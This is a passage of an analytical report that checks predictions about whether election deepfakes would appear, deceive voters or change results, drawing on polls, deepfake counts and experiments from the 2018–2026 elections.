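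The "no" side won the bet. Tim Hwang, who ran an AI ethics program at Harvard and MIT, had asked in the story why nobody had seen such a video yet. That December, Hwang (2018) wrote in *Don't Worry About Deepfakes. Worry About Why People Fall for Them* that the technology had not appeared in the midterm elections. On a forecasting website, 81 people had given a combined forecast of 20% for a narrower version of the bet, limited to national candidates in the United States (Metaculus' *Will a "Deepfake" video about a national U.S. political candidate*). That looks sensible, but a single question can't show much, since even an event with a 40% chance fails to happen more often than not.

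Few later predictions about election deepfakes were as precise as this bet, which had a deadline and a number. But it covered only part of what people feared. Two million people could watch a deepfake without believing it, and the bet excluded misleading videos made in other ways. Valley News reports that a clip of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, got more than 3 million views after someone distorted it to make her speech sound slurred. That clip would not have counted because it was a simple edit of a real video.

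### Four kinds of prediction

Before an election, people may say that they are worried about deepfakes, or they may predict that deepfakes will appear, deceive voters, or change the result. Worry is a feeling, so events can't prove it wrong. Researchers can check the three predictions, but each is harder to check than the one before. They can count deepfakes, although they will miss some. They need a survey or an experiment to find out whether a deepfake deceived anyone. To find out whether it changed the result, they have to estimate how people would have voted without it.

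Someone can firmly expect deepfakes to appear and still think they are very unlikely to decide an election. Suppose a poll respondent thinks there is a 90% chance that a deepfake of a candidate will circulate, a 50% chance that it will then fool many voters, and a 5% chance that fooling them will change the winner. Her estimates imply about a 2% chance (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.05) that the deepfake will change the result. A pollster could correctly report that she expects deepfakes in the election, and a careless reader could conclude that she expects them to decide it.

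### Warnings before 2020

Many early warnings described what deepfakes could do. In July 2018, the Associated Press reported in *‘Deepfake’ videos latest move in high-tech election deception* that Republicans and Democrats predicted deepfakes would become the latest weapon in disinformation campaigns against Western democracies. Senator Marco Rubio told the news agency that a well-timed fake could create "real chaos and instability on the eve of an election", according to Talking Points Memo's *Fears Grow Over Deceptive ‘Deepfake’ Videos Made To Sway Elections*. Another Republican senator, Sasse, asked readers of *This new technology could send American politics into a tailspin* (2018) to imagine such fakes appearing two years later.

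In *Experts say deepfakes could swing the 2020 election*, the journalist Benson described a scenario in which a video of the Democratic candidate saying something unforgivable goes viral the day before the vote, and Donald Trump shares it. News agencies expose it as a fake the next day, when people are already voting, and Trump wins. Benson said that this could happen, not that it would, so no election result could have proved him wrong. The same is true of Rubio's warning.

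John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said in Defense One's *How Deepfakes Could Disrupt the 2020 US Election* (2019) that he thought deepfakes would feature in the 2020 election. Hwang had bet that they would make no significant appearance. Neither man said what would count as "a feature" or as "significant", so both could have claimed to be right if a handful of obscure fakes had appeared.

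Researchers quoted by Valley News feared that it was only a matter of time before someone used a deepfake for maximum damage. One, the forensics expert Hany Farid, estimated that people working to make synthetic video outnumbered those working to detect it by 100 to 1. That imbalance was a reason to expect that fakes would deceive people. But the prediction had no deadline, so no number of elections without a damaging deepfake could disprove it.

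### What Americans expected in 2024

ChatGPT and easy image generators revived these fears. By late 2023 the warnings had grown "louder and more urgent", according to the Associated Press' *Poll shows most US adults think AI will add to election misinformation* (2023). Before the presidential election, three polls using probability samples asked Americans what they expected. AP-NORC (2023) interviewed 1,017 adults in October 2023. *AI & Politics '24* (Rainie and Husser, 2024) reports an Elon University poll of 1,020 adults from April 2024. For *American Trends Panel Wave 153* (2024), Pew Research Center asked 4,878 people, a random half of its sample, about AI in late August and early September.

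| Poll | What people were asked | Result | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | Whether AI would do more to increase or decrease false or misleading information in the election, or make little difference | 58% increase; 34% not much difference; 6% decrease | Appearance |
| Pew Research Center | Whether AI would be used mostly for good or bad purposes during the campaign | 39% bad; 5% good; 27% both equally; 28% not sure | Appearance |
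| Rainie and Husser | How confident they were that most voters could detect faked video | 69% not confident; 15% confident; 15% not sure | Deception |
| Rainie and Husser | How likely it was that using AI to make fake information, video or audio would affect the election's outcome | 70% likely; 12% unlikely; 16% not sure | Changed result |
| Pew Research Center | How concerned they were that people trying to influence the election would use AI to spread fake or misleading information | 57% extremely or very; 25% somewhat; 6% not too or not at all; 10% not sure | Worry |

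More Americans appeared to expect AI fakes to affect the election outcome (70% in Elon's poll) than expected AI to increase false information at all (58% in AP-NORC's). It's hard to see how AI fakes could do the first without the second. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the margin of error on the difference between the polls is about 5 points. Opinion may have shifted in the six months between them, but the questions also differed. AP-NORC let people say that AI wouldn't make much difference, and a third did. Elon's poll named a specific abuse and asked how likely it was to affect the outcome.

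Other answers in the Elon survey suggest that many people did not mean "affect the outcome" literally. Most respondents (78%) thought AI was likely to affect the outcome through at least one of three abuses, which were manipulating social media, making fake material and persuading people not to vote. But only 39% of the same people said AI would hurt the election process, and 5% said it would help. So at least 34% thought AI was likely to affect the outcome but didn't say it would help or hurt, mostly because they weren't sure or expected little impact. The phrase is also ambiguous, since a fake that moves a few hundred votes affects the count without changing the winner.

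Nearly eight times as many of Pew's respondents expected mostly bad uses of AI as expected mostly good ones, but 55% expected an equal mix or weren't sure. The prediction of mostly bad uses would be hard to check because someone would have to list the uses of AI in the campaign and decide which were bad. Using AI to translate a speech would presumably count as good, but few people are likely to think of that when a pollster asks.

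Many people also made these predictions after hearing little about AI tools. In AP-NORC's poll, 54% had heard or read only a little or nothing about them, yet about 98% answered the question about false information, which had no explicit "don't know" option. In Pew's poll, which offered "not sure", older people were the most worried and the least certain. Pew Research Center's *Americans in both parties are concerned over the impact of AI* (2024) reports that 68% of people aged 65 and over were extremely or very concerned, compared with 48% of those under 30. But 39% of the older group weren't sure how AI would be used in the campaign, compared with 17% of the younger group.

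### From "likely" to "afraid"

Elon asked about a changed election result, but summaries presented the answers as other kinds of prediction. The opening page of Rainie and Husser's report says that 73% believe AI "will be used to manipulate social media", a prediction that manipulation will occur. The university's press release, from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, was headlined *More than three-fourths of Americans fear abuses of artificial intelligence* (2024). A day later, The Independent's *Wide majority of Americans worry AI will be used to influence 2024* (2024) reported that 78% were "at least somewhat if not very concerned".

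The question was about likelihood, not concern. *There Is Bipartisan Concern About the Use of AI* (2023), AP-NORC's summary of its own poll, also confused the two. It described a majority as concerned about the spread of misinformation, when AP-NORC had asked respondents whether they expected it to increase. Reporting predictions as worries makes them impossible to check against what happened.

### Doubts about other voters

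People were more pessimistic about other voters than about themselves. In the Elon poll, 47% were not confident that they could detect a faked video, and 69% were not confident that most voters could. Psychologists call the belief that media influence others more than oneself the third-person effect. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) suggests that this effect may explain why fears about AI and elections are so widespread.

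The Elon figures are weaker evidence than they look that people underestimate others' ability to detect faked video. Only 38% were confident in their own ability. If those 38% were right about themselves and everyone else couldn't detect a faked video, then most voters couldn't, and the 69% who doubted them had good reason to. To show that people underestimate others, researchers would have to test how many can spot a fake.

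### Concern and exposure in Britain

*Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy, Enock and colleagues, 2024) reports a British survey that compared worry about deepfakes with experience of them. The researchers questioned 1,403 adults for the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for AI and data science, about a month before the July 2024 general election. They recruited people through Prolific and matched the sample to the population on age, gender and ethnicity. They found that 90.4% were very or somewhat concerned about the spread of deepfakes, and 87.4% were concerned about their effect on election results.

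Concern about elections was high, but the survey asked about eight possible consequences of deepfakes, and elections had the lowest of the seven figures the paper gives. The highest was 94.3%, for child sexual abuse material. As with the food labels in Hallman's survey, people could express concern about everything. They also didn't seem to apply this concern to what they watched or heard, since about 70% trusted online audio and video to be genuine, at least somewhat.

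In the survey, 34.1% of people said they had seen a deepfake of a politician, but far fewer said yes on a stricter test that asked about specific examples. Sippy and colleagues described six real deepfakes that had circulated in Britain, such as audio of Keir Starmer swearing at his staff, and asked people whether they had come across each one. On average, 9.1% said they had. The survey also described five invented deepfakes, such as a video of David Cameron withdrawing support for Ukraine, and on average 3.5% claimed to have seen them. Like opinions on Bishop's fictitious law, those claims can't come from real knowledge.

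Subtracting one average from the other gives an estimate of true recall, assuming people are as likely to falsely remember seeing a real deepfake as an invented one. The paper gives this as 5.7%, although its rounded averages differ by 5.6 points. It also wrongly describes the figure as the share of people exposed to political deepfakes in Britain, when it is the average for a single deepfake. The share who had seen at least one of the six could range from about 6%, if the same people had seen all of them, to about 34% (6 × 5.7%), if nobody had seen more than one. The survey supports the claim that concern was much more common than experience, but not that only one person in 18 had seen a political deepfake.

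That gap doesn't show that the concern was unreasonable either. Most people have never had a house fire, but they are right to want smoke alarms. The survey would also have missed any deepfake released on the eve of the vote.

### Experts who sounded the alarm

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum (2024) named misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term threat in its annual report on global risks, and attributed the growing concern largely to AI. According to IISD, a sustainability research institute, the ranking came from a survey of 1,490 experts from academia, business, government, international bodies and civil society, who rated the severity of risks over one, two and ten years. Extreme weather came second on the two-year list.

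Commentators on election deepfakes often cite this ranking, but it contains no prediction about them. The experts rated the severity of the risk from misinformation, which includes ordinary lies, not whether a deepfake would change a particular result. The ranking is best treated as a measure of worry, as are two surveys that Simon and Altay cite. In one, 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. In the other, 84% of the public in eight countries were concerned about fake content made with AI. AI researchers know more than the public about what the technology can produce, but not necessarily about what changes a vote.

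Political experts gave more specific warnings. McKenzie (2023), in *Is That Real?*, reports that experts at the University of Virginia were concerned that campaigns would release deepfake attack ads at the last minute to swing an election. A week earlier, in response to such fears, the Federal Election Commission had invited comments on a proposal to cover deepfakes in its ban on fraudulent campaign advertising. Axios' *How AI will turbocharge misinformation* (2023) reported that many experts saw a "near-certain rise in misinformation". That prediction concerns the amount of misinformation and could come true without changing any votes.

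### Experts who expected little effect

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, predicted that AI-generated misinformation would have modest effects at best. They examined three concerns: that AI would produce more misinformation, make it more convincing, and tailor it to each person. On quantity, they argued that misinformation was already plentiful and easy to produce, and that most people read little of it because they don't want it. On quality, they noted that people had long been able to make convincing fakes with Photoshop. On tailoring, they argued that AI doesn't reduce the cost of reaching people, and that targeted political advertising has small effects anyway.

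They also pointed out that AI can make reliable news more appealing. They estimated that, because people see so much more reliable news than misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance. A simple calculation gives about the same range. If misinformation is 5% of what people read, a 1% rise in reading of reliable news adds 0.95% to total reading, and reading of misinformation would have to rise by 19% to match it. If misinformation is 1% of the total, reading of it would have to rise by 99%.

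This is a good argument about what people read over a whole year, but it doesn't cover Benson's scenario, in which one video reaches millions of people the day before a vote. If a candidate leads by 200 votes in a small district, a fake that makes 101 of that candidate's voters switch to the runner-up changes the winner. Simon, Altay and Mercier also acknowledge that the argument relies on evidence from rich democracies with competitive media.

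The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reached a similar conclusion in *The LLaMA is out of the bag* in 2023, after someone leaked a powerful language model made by Meta. They thought the cost of producing disinformation was not what limited it. But they wrote that the biggest threat was probably a model's ability to hold a personalized conversation, which can persuade people better than a single message sent to everyone. Counting deepfakes would therefore not test their main concern.

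Others expected less harm than the alarmed experts did, but didn't rule out serious harm. Brookings published an analysis arguing that many of the fears were overblown, but that AI could still do real harm by changing how misinformation is made and spread. In *Political Disinformation and AI*, the security expert Schneier wrote that it wasn't clear how effective AI disinformation would be. In The New Yorker's *We've Been Wrong to Worry About Deepfakes (So Far)* (2023), the historian Daniel Immerwahr considered why deepfakes had done so little of the expected damage to politics. One suggestion was that people have good instincts for when they are being deceived.

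None of these experts gave a probability, so the two sides may have disagreed less than they seemed to. Someone who thought a deepfake had a 3% chance of deciding a major election in 2024 could have called the risk alarming or the fears overblown.

### Before the 2026 midterms

The skeptics felt that 2024 had proved them right and expected the same in later elections. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they didn't think effective AI disinformation was just a matter of time, because better tools don't make people want more misinformation. They listed earlier alarms that had come to little, including those over OpenAI's GPT-2 model in 2019, and noted that worries about retouched photographs had led to a bill in Congress in 1912. Simon and Altay wrote in July 2025 that people should be skeptical of claims that AI will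 upend future elections.

Both predictions covered the November 2026 midterms, but neither included a threshold for judging it wrong. Repeated false alarms are also weaker evidence when the technology keeps improving, since a fake that fooled few people in 2020 may be a poor guide to the effect of a much better one. The argument about demand is stronger because it doesn't depend on how good the fakes are.

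Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, made a more pessimistic prediction. An article in The Fulcrum quotes him as saying of the people behind a deepfake in his race, "They're hoping the older generation won't realize it's an AI-generated lie." The article argues that people who are unfamiliar with deepfakes are more easily fooled by them and are also more likely to vote. In the 2022 midterms, about 68% of people aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 27.6% of those aged 18 to 24. Massie lost, but the article concedes that the deepfake was probably not the reason and that two races don't prove a pattern.

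Massie's prediction was about deception, so researchers could test it by showing the video to people of different ages. Older people would not necessarily do worse. They were the most worried about AI fakes in Pew's 2024 poll, which might make them more suspicious of a video like this one, or of real videos too. The main 2026 election polls that covered AI concentrated on data centers, so there is little in them to compare with what Americans expected of deepfakes in 2024.

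## What was measured in the elections of 2024 to 2026

Researchers have counted deepfakes in many elections, but they have measured how many people saw them in only a few. They have mainly used experiments to study whether people believe deepfakes, and nobody has directly measured how many votes a deepfake changed.

### Counting deepfakes in 2024

The Alan Turing Institute confirmed 27 cases of AI-made disinformation and deepfakes that went viral during European election campaigns in 2024, 16 in the British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. It found almost no evidence that AI had affected the elections, according to VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election?* (2024).

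The News Literacy Project, a nonprofit, collected nearly 1,000 falsehoods about the 2024 US election. About 6% of them involved generative AI. Seven times as many involved cheap fakes, which are misleading media made without AI, such as a real video that someone has slowed down or cut.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 uses of AI that WIRED magazine had recorded in the 2024 elections worldwide. They judged that 39 were not meant to deceive. In one of these, a Californian candidate with laryngitis typed messages for a clone of his own voice to read out. Of the other 39, four were financial scams and 35 were attempts to deceive people about politics. They estimated that making similar content without AI, by hiring a voice actor or a Photoshop expert, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each case. One video on WIRED's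 list showed a hired stage actor and used no AI.

The cost estimates show that the makers didn't need AI, but they don't show that the fakes were harmless, since cheap fakes can also deceive people. Sorting cases by deceptive intent can also leave out uses of AI that influence voters openly. In Indonesia, AI-generated cartoon avatars gave the presidential candidate Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, a more likable image. He won, and the avatars may have influenced more voters than many deceptive fakes did.

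All three counts include only items that somebody noticed and reported, so they are likely to miss fakes that spread through private messages, and they would miss any fake so good that nobody recognized it. An item with ten million views also counts the same as one with far fewer. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that WIRED's list may have many gaps. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund has 133 entries, though it began in September 2023.

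*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) cites a study that used detection software on a large sample of ordinary users' X posts about the 2024 presidential election and classified about 12% of the images as AI-generated. This is much higher than the News Literacy Project's 6%, but the two figures are compatible because many AI images are jokes or decoration that fact-checkers would not check. Anyone who quotes a number of "deepfakes" therefore needs to say whether it includes such images.

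Gueorguieva and colleagues also searched for AI content in the websites, X accounts and emails of American candidates from 2023 to 2025, starting from a list of 12,977 names. Detectable AI content rose significantly, and challengers produced more of it than incumbents. Much of it is routine campaign writing. The study is unusual in covering state and local races, where a few votes can matter. One candidate for mayor in Louisiana partly blamed a deepfake ad for his defeat. A losing candidate's explanation is weak evidence, but researchers have rarely studied elections like his.

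### How many people saw them

The Canadian federal election of April 2025 provides better evidence about exposure. In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) ran a detector on 187,778 image posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit during the week of the vote. It flagged 5.9% of them as AI-generated. On X the share was 7.9%, but those posts received 0.5% of all views. On average, a flagged post on X got about one-seventeenth as many views as other image posts there.

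A second AI model sorted the flagged images by what they seemed meant to communicate. Those it classed as politically harmful received 0.1% of all views on X. The paper says most of the flagged images were benign or non-political, but its figure is 49.4%. It also calls every AI-generated image a deepfake, even those that don't show a real person.

The detector's mistakes hardly affect these results. In a test on images from the same platforms, it caught 77.9% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the real ones. If the true share of AI images is t, then

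0.779t + 0.008(1 − t) = 0.059

which gives a t of about 6.6%. The study's bigger limitation is that it left out video, audio and private messages, as well as X accounts with fewer than 100 followers.

A low average can also hide the fakes that matter most. Fabricated images realistic enough to pass for news photographs were less common but got more views than most other political AI images. The warnings before 2020 were mostly about one convincing fake appearing at the worst possible moment, and a study of averages can't rule that out.

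### Slovakia, New Hampshire and Ireland

Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023 is the election most often said to have been decided by a deepfake. Two days before the vote, a recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election with a journalist. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. The recording appeared during the legal pre-election ban on campaigning, which made it harder to rebut. Two exit polls put Progressive Slovakia in first place, but it lost to Robert Fico's party, Smer, 18% to 23%.

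The recording can't explain that reversal. Exit polls question people who have just voted, and by then the recording had been circulating for two days, so any votes it changed would have shown up in the exit polls as well as in the count. The exit polls were wrong, perhaps because Smer's voters were less willing to talk to interviewers.

Smer's lead was almost 150,000 votes, so the recording would have had to move about 74,000 people directly from Progressive Slovakia to Smer to change which party came first. Even if Progressive Slovakia had come first, Fico might have become prime minister, because any government needed several parties. Šimečka may still have lost votes because of the recording, but there is no good estimate of how many, since nobody interviewed the same voters before and after they heard it.

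In January 2024, two days before the New Hampshire primary, voters got phone calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged Democrats not to vote. State investigators put the number of calls at between 5,000 and 25,000. Biden won easily, even though his supporters had to write in his name. Nobody measured the effect on turnout. If, for illustration, 2% of 25,000 recipients had stayed home because of the call, he would have lost about 500 votes out of more than 120,000 cast. As Kapoor and Narayanan point out, the trick worked only on people who believed that the president was calling them personally to ask them not to vote.

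A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a deepfake video imitated a bulletin from the national broadcaster, RTÉ. It showed Catherine Connolly, the leading candidate, announcing her withdrawal. The video got nearly 30,000 views on Facebook before Meta took it down. Connolly won with 63% of the vote, almost half a million votes ahead of her nearest rival, so the video could not have come close to changing the result.

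All three fakes appeared in the last days of a campaign, as many had warned. The Irish and American ones did not change the winner, partly because neither race was close.

### Whether deepfakes deceive and persuade

Experiments can measure belief directly, but their results depend heavily on what the fake shows. The political scientists Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger presented a large sample of Americans with invented scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren. Nearly half of those who saw a deepfake video believed the scandal had happened. A similar share believed the same story in text or audio, so video added little.

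Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick found much less deception when they showed 2,005 people in Britain a deepfake of Barack Obama crudely insulting Donald Trump. About 16% were deceived, 33% weren't sure and 51% weren't deceived. The two studies' results most likely differ because a crude public insult is out of character for Obama, while a political scandal is a familiar story. Vaccari and Chadwick used a deepfake from 2018, so its quality may also have contributed.

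Both experiments are several years old. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reports a Utah Valley University study in which deepfakes scored at least as high as real videos for credibility and were as effective at changing opinions. But that comparison doesn't show whether either had a large effect, since both could have moved opinion by only one point.

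Ordinary political ads move opinion very little. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 randomized experiments on ads during the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, seeing an ad changed a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and changed vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points. If an ad with that effect reached half of all voters, it would raise a candidate's support by 0.35 percentage points. If those votes all came from the opponent, the gap between the candidates would change by 0.7 percentage points, enough to decide only a very close race.

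A deepfake of an invented scandal could do more damage than a typical ad because it shows people something new and shocking. In a Dutch experiment with 278 people, a deepfake of a Christian Democratic politician joking about the crucifixion lowered opinions of him but not of his party. Researchers can't ethically test the most worrying case, a convincing fake released just before a real election, so estimates of its effect will always involve some guesswork.

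Narayanan and Kapoor's main concern in 2023 was personalized conversation. In experiments where people discussed an election with a chatbot, a single conversation typically changed their rating of a candidate by a few points out of 100. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a less alarming result from a field experiment, which should be closer to ordinary life than a one-off test. The experiment doesn't cover deepfakes, but its result makes it less likely that other uses of AI were quietly changing many votes.

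People can also recognize a fake and still be influenced by it, according to Travis Ridout, a political scientist who tracks AI-made ads (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). Caricatures can likewise influence people, though nobody takes them for photographs. Tests of whether people can spot a deepfake therefore don't fully measure its influence.

### Real footage dismissed as fake

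Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that some experts worry less about people believing fakes than about people doubting everything. Politicians can exploit this doubt by claiming that real images are fake, and researchers call the benefit they get the liar's dividend. In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was made with AI, though the crowd was real.

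The experiments suggest that people dismiss real footage when it is unwelcome. Barari and his colleagues also asked Americans to tell real videos from deepfakes. One real video showed Obama privately telling Russia's president that he would have more flexibility after his reelection. Fifty-eight percent of Republicans believed it was authentic, but only 22% of Democrats did. Party loyalty strongly affected how people judged the real videos but had little effect on how they judged the deepfakes.

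Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the liar's dividend in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who dismissed a true report of a scandal as misinformation gained support when the report was in writing. The tactic mostly failed when there was a video, though that may change as people see more convincing fakes.

It is harder to say how much of this doubt comes from deepfakes, because partisans rejected unwelcome evidence long before deepfakes existed. Vaccari and Chadwick's experiment links the two more directly, since people left unsure by the deepfake also trusted news on social media less. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite research suggesting that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media generally than to change how people feel about one candidate. If that is right, counting only changed votes would miss much of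 the harm.

### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI ads in the 2024 American election cycle. For the 2026 midterms, the total was $187 million, more than 3,000 times as much, according to Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads.

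The Wesleyan Media Project published running totals during the campaign. The first two are in its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and Rogelberg reports the third.

| Date in 2026 | AI ads found | Estimated spending | Share from Republican or conservative sponsors | Share with no AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 52% |
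| September 4 | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 69% |
| October 11 | 220 | over $137 million | 81% | over 70% |

The researchers find the ads by following news reports, searching for ads with an AI disclaimer, and using reports from AdImpact, a company that tracks advertising. Their staff also watch ads and flag any that seem to use AI, and other team members then confirm the use of AI. AdImpact estimates how much the sponsor spent to show each ad on television and online.

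The total is a minimum because no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose their use of AI. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, says the team can catch obvious deepfakes, such as one showing Barack Obama patting a Republican candidate in Maine on the back while the candidate holds a pile of cash. The team misses subtler uses, and ads without a disclaimer are harder to find, so the true share of undisclosed ads is probably higher than the table shows.

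The count probably exaggerates how fast AI ads spread. The staff had just begun flagging ads in May, so some of the later growth must come from a more thorough search. But 20 of the first 33 ads had premiered since the start of April, which suggests most of the growth was real. In May, AI ads made up only about 1% of the nearly $2 billion spent on advertising in races for Congress and governor.

The $187 million includes ads that merely used AI in place of stock footage, for example to show a handshake, so it does not measure deception. Many of the ads relied on humor and exaggeration, according to *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026). Spencer Pratt appeared as Batman during his unsuccessful run for mayor of Los Angeles, and Steve Hilton appeared as a gladiator during his unsuccessful run for governor of California. An industry study described in *Human-Made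 Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) found that consumers tended to prefer human-made ads. This is only slight evidence against the idea that AI makes ads more effective, because an attack ad can work even if people dislike it.

Other ads were clearly deepfakes, and their most frequent target was James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. One ad by his opponent, Ken Paxton, showed an AI-generated Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech he never gave. PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, reports that a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six AI videos mocking him within several days. The Express Tribune (2026) describes a video from the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm in which a computer-altered Talarico recited posts he had written years earlier and added comments such as "So true." The label "AI-generated"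 appeared in small type in a corner. A viewer who knew that Talarico had written the posts could still wrongly believe that he had read them out approvingly on camera.

In 2026, campaigns paid to put AI ads on television, where viewers saw them whether they wanted to or not. This weakens the skeptics' argument that AI misinformation will do little harm because few people want it. There is still reason to expect little harm, because political advertising has a small effect on average.

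### Why Talarico's victory proves little

Talarico won in a year when Republicans lost widely and a Democrat also won the governorship of Texas, so his win does not show that the deepfakes failed. If the AI ads reduced his support by 2 points and the national mood raised it by 6, he would have won even though the ads worked.

The AI videos also competed with many other ads. Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026) lists an October 1 release that reports more than $112 million in ad spending on the race between September 8 and 27 alone, 82.5% of it from outside groups. Thomas Massie's defeat in Kentucky after a deepfake is just as hard to interpret, because Trump had endorsed his challenger and the race drew $33 million in spending.

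Comparing Talarico's margin with that of the Democrat who won the governorship would remove the effect of the national mood on Texas, but not the effects of differences between the candidates, their opponents and their budgets. A campaign could get a much better answer by showing an AI ad in randomly chosen areas and comparing the votes there with votes in the other areas, but it would have good reasons to keep the results private.

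### Scoring the predictions

Several predictions about 2024 and 2026 are specific enough to score. For example, in a March 2026 Marist University survey, 85% of Americans thought AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the midterms, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026).

| Prediction | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI would increase false information in the 2024 US election (58%, AP-NORC) | AI was involved in about 6% of the falsehoods on one large list | Probably right, but the increase was small |
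| AI would be used mostly for bad purposes in the 2024 campaign (39%, Pew Research Center) | Half of 78 known cases worldwide had no deceptive intent | Probably wrong |
| Most voters can't detect faked video (69% not confident that they can, Rainie and Husser) | In experiments, between 16% and nearly half of viewers were deceived | Too pessimistic for some fakes, close for others |
| AI fakes were likely to affect the outcome in 2024 (70%, Rainie and Husser) | No good evidence of an effect on who won | Very probably wrong, if "outcome" means the winner |
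| AI misinformation would have modest effects at best (Simon, Altay and Mercier) | No large effect has come to light | Right so far |
| AI content would spread misinformation about the 2026 midterms (85%, Marist) | Campaigns paid to show invented scenes of their opponents | Right |

The public was good at predicting whether AI fakes would appear but bad at predicting whether they would matter. This is partly because the first kind of prediction is so easy to get right, since a single misleading AI ad would have been enough to prove the 85% of respondents in Marist's poll correct.

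Bad uses are more likely than good ones to make the news, so WIRED's list probably overstates their share, which makes the prediction of mostly bad uses look even weaker. But the list covers the whole world, while Pew asked only about the American campaign.

The prediction about the 2024 outcome matters most. Harris would have won with Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, which she lost by a total of about 230,000 votes. To change the result, AI fakes would have needed to switch at least 115,000 voters in those states from Harris to Trump, or keep about twice as many of her supporters from voting. An effect that large seems unlikely, given how few fakes are known and how weakly ordinary ads affect voters. It can't be ruled out entirely, and Parsons (2024), in *What happened to the ‘AI election’?*, reports that some experts thought the full story was not yet known.

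Experts who expected fakes to have little effect have been more accurate than those who warned about them. But a poll with a 3-point margin of error would not detect a fake that moved half a percent of voters, which could decide a close election. The lack of evidence of an effect is convincing for elections with wide margins, but for close ones, such as many local races, it mostly reflects a lack of careful study.

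Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that AI disinformation would not inevitably become effective. The supply of AI ads grew enormously between 2024 and 2026, which makes this period the hardest test of their prediction so far. But no one has yet estimated how those ads affected votes, so the midterms can't be used as proof for either side.

### Did the warnings prevent the harm?

People who warned of the danger can reply that little happened because everyone was prepared, which is plausible in principle. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* describes the preparations in the United States before the 2024 vote, which included new laws in 16 states and advice to election officials on AI fakes. OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates in the month before the election. Many were presumably jokes, but a few could have led to convincing fakes.

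Cheap fakes are a problem for this reply. Restrictions on AI tools don't stop anyone from slowing down a video or hiring an actor, and Kapoor and Narayanan found that either would have cost very little. Anyone the safeguards stopped from making a deepfake could have made a cheap fake instead. The safeguards could have prevented serious harm only if deepfakes were much more persuasive than other fakes, and Barari and his colleagues found that they weren't.

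The midterms are also evidence against the reply. By 2026 at least 29 states had laws on AI in campaign ads, yet spending on ads that used AI rose more than 3,000-fold. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that candidates in states with such laws produced modestly less AI content in federal races, but not measurably less overall. This is only indirect evidence, because the laws mostly cover deceptive content and the study measured all AI content. A law could have prevented the worst deepfakes without changing the total much.

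The reply is more convincing for robocalls. Within weeks of the New Hampshire calls, the Federal Communications Commission declared AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal, and it later fined the man behind the calls $6 million. That probably discouraged some imitators, but he had made the calls even though rules against deceptive robocalls had existed for years.

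## How polls enter AI policy and how to weigh them

Most American states have passed laws on AI in campaign ads, although nobody has measured how many votes such ads change. Legislators often have to act before evidence is available, and polls are quick, cheap and easy to quote. Tahaei and colleagues note that US government documents on AI policy frequently cite survey results. But many of the polls that reach legislators come from organizations that want them to vote a particular way.

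### From a sponsor to a legislator

A poll's sponsor pays for it, approves the questions and decides whether to publish the answers. Because sponsors can keep unwelcome results private, published polls will tend to favor their sponsors even if each one is done honestly. A press release then reduces the questionnaire to a headline figure, which a newsletter may repeat. A lobbyist or a witness at a hearing may cite the figure to a legislator when hardly anyone in the room has seen the question that produced it.

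Some poll sponsors say openly that they want to influence policy. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for AI regulation, says its mission is to convey how Americans feel about AI in order to "pressure lawmakers to take action".

Sponsors also choose when to release a poll and whom to reach with it. In May 2025, as the Senate took up a proposed ban on state AI laws, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media published a poll of 1,022 voters. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 70% said Congress should not prohibit such laws because doing so could roll back protections for children. Because the poll's statement included this reason, some of the 70% may simply want children protected.

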